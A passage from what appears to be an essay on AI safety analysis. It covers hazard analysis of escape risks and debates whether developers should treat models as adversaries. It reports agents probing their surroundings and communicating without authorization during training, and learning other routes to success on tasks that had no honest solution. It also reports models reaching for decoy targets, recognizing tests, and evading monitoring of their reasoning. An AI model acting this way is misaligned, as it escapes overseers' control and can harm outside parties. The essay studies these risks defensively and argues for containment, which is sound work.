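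Researchers have begun to apply the method to AI. Goemans and colleagues list it among the ways a developer could check that a safety case covers all the major risks. In a 2025 paper on hazard analysis for frontier AI, Simon Mylius tried it on a published safety-case sketch and reported that it can identify causes that less structured analysis may miss. This is encouraging, but as with STRIDE, finding more causes does not yet show that the method reduces accidents.

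Leveson's method can show that nobody would tell the right person about an escape, but it doesn't estimate whether the current model can escape. That still requires comparing what an escape takes with the model's means. A developer with a limited budget needs both analyses, because a gap in reporting matters more when the model can escape.

### Is the system an adversary?

Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, disputes the comparison with security. In a 2023 reply to Yudkowsky, he argued that computer security is unusual because intelligent opponents search for every flaw. Machine learning has no such opponent unless someone creates one, and training need not do that. A developer shapes what a model tends to do, whereas a bank has no influence over what burglars want. If training works, the model doesn't look for the nearest unblocked strategy, because it isn't trying to get past the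 block.

Some of OpenAI's evidence supports him. When OpenAI reran its main kind of test with the instructions and software that customers' models get, the tendency to attack surrounding systems fell more than a hundredfold in some cases. OpenAI also built decoy targets around the hardest ExploitGym tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra is far better at cyberattacks, so a more capable model is not necessarily more willing to attack surrounding systems.

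OpenAI, however, found that its agents probed their surroundings more and more during a training run that contributed to the July model, and that training had reinforced the behavior. Unauthorized communication also increased. The developers did not set out to train an adversary, but they rewarded success on tasks, some of which had no honest solution, and the agents learned to look for other ways to succeed. Pope's claim that training need not produce an adversary can be true even when a particular training run produces something that acts like one.

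Yudkowsky agrees with Pope about the goal, and has argued that developers should never build a system that searches for ways to hurt them and then try to stop it. The two disagree about how likely ordinary training is to avoid producing such a system, and so about what a developer should assume before knowing the result.

Tests of willingness can't easily settle that. A model that avoids the decoys in all 300 independent tests could still misbehave as often as 1 percent of the time. At that rate, 12 of 1,200 agents would misbehave, and a single agent started the main message board in July. A model may also behave better when it recognizes a test. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than its predecessor and, in some tests, was better at evading the monitoring of its reasoning.

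Treating a harmless model as an adversary makes a developer's work somewhat slower and less convenient. OpenAI expected its extra checks on Astra to interrupt some legitimate work. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the July incident and Astra's abilities as reasons to strengthen monitoring and containment throughout training. Treating an adversarial model as harmless can harm a company that had no part in the decision, as happened to Hugging Face. Until a developer has evidence of good behavior from ordinary use as well as from tests, it is safer to keep the AI system on the list of adversaries and write "unwilling" beside any attack pruned because the system is not expected to attempt it.
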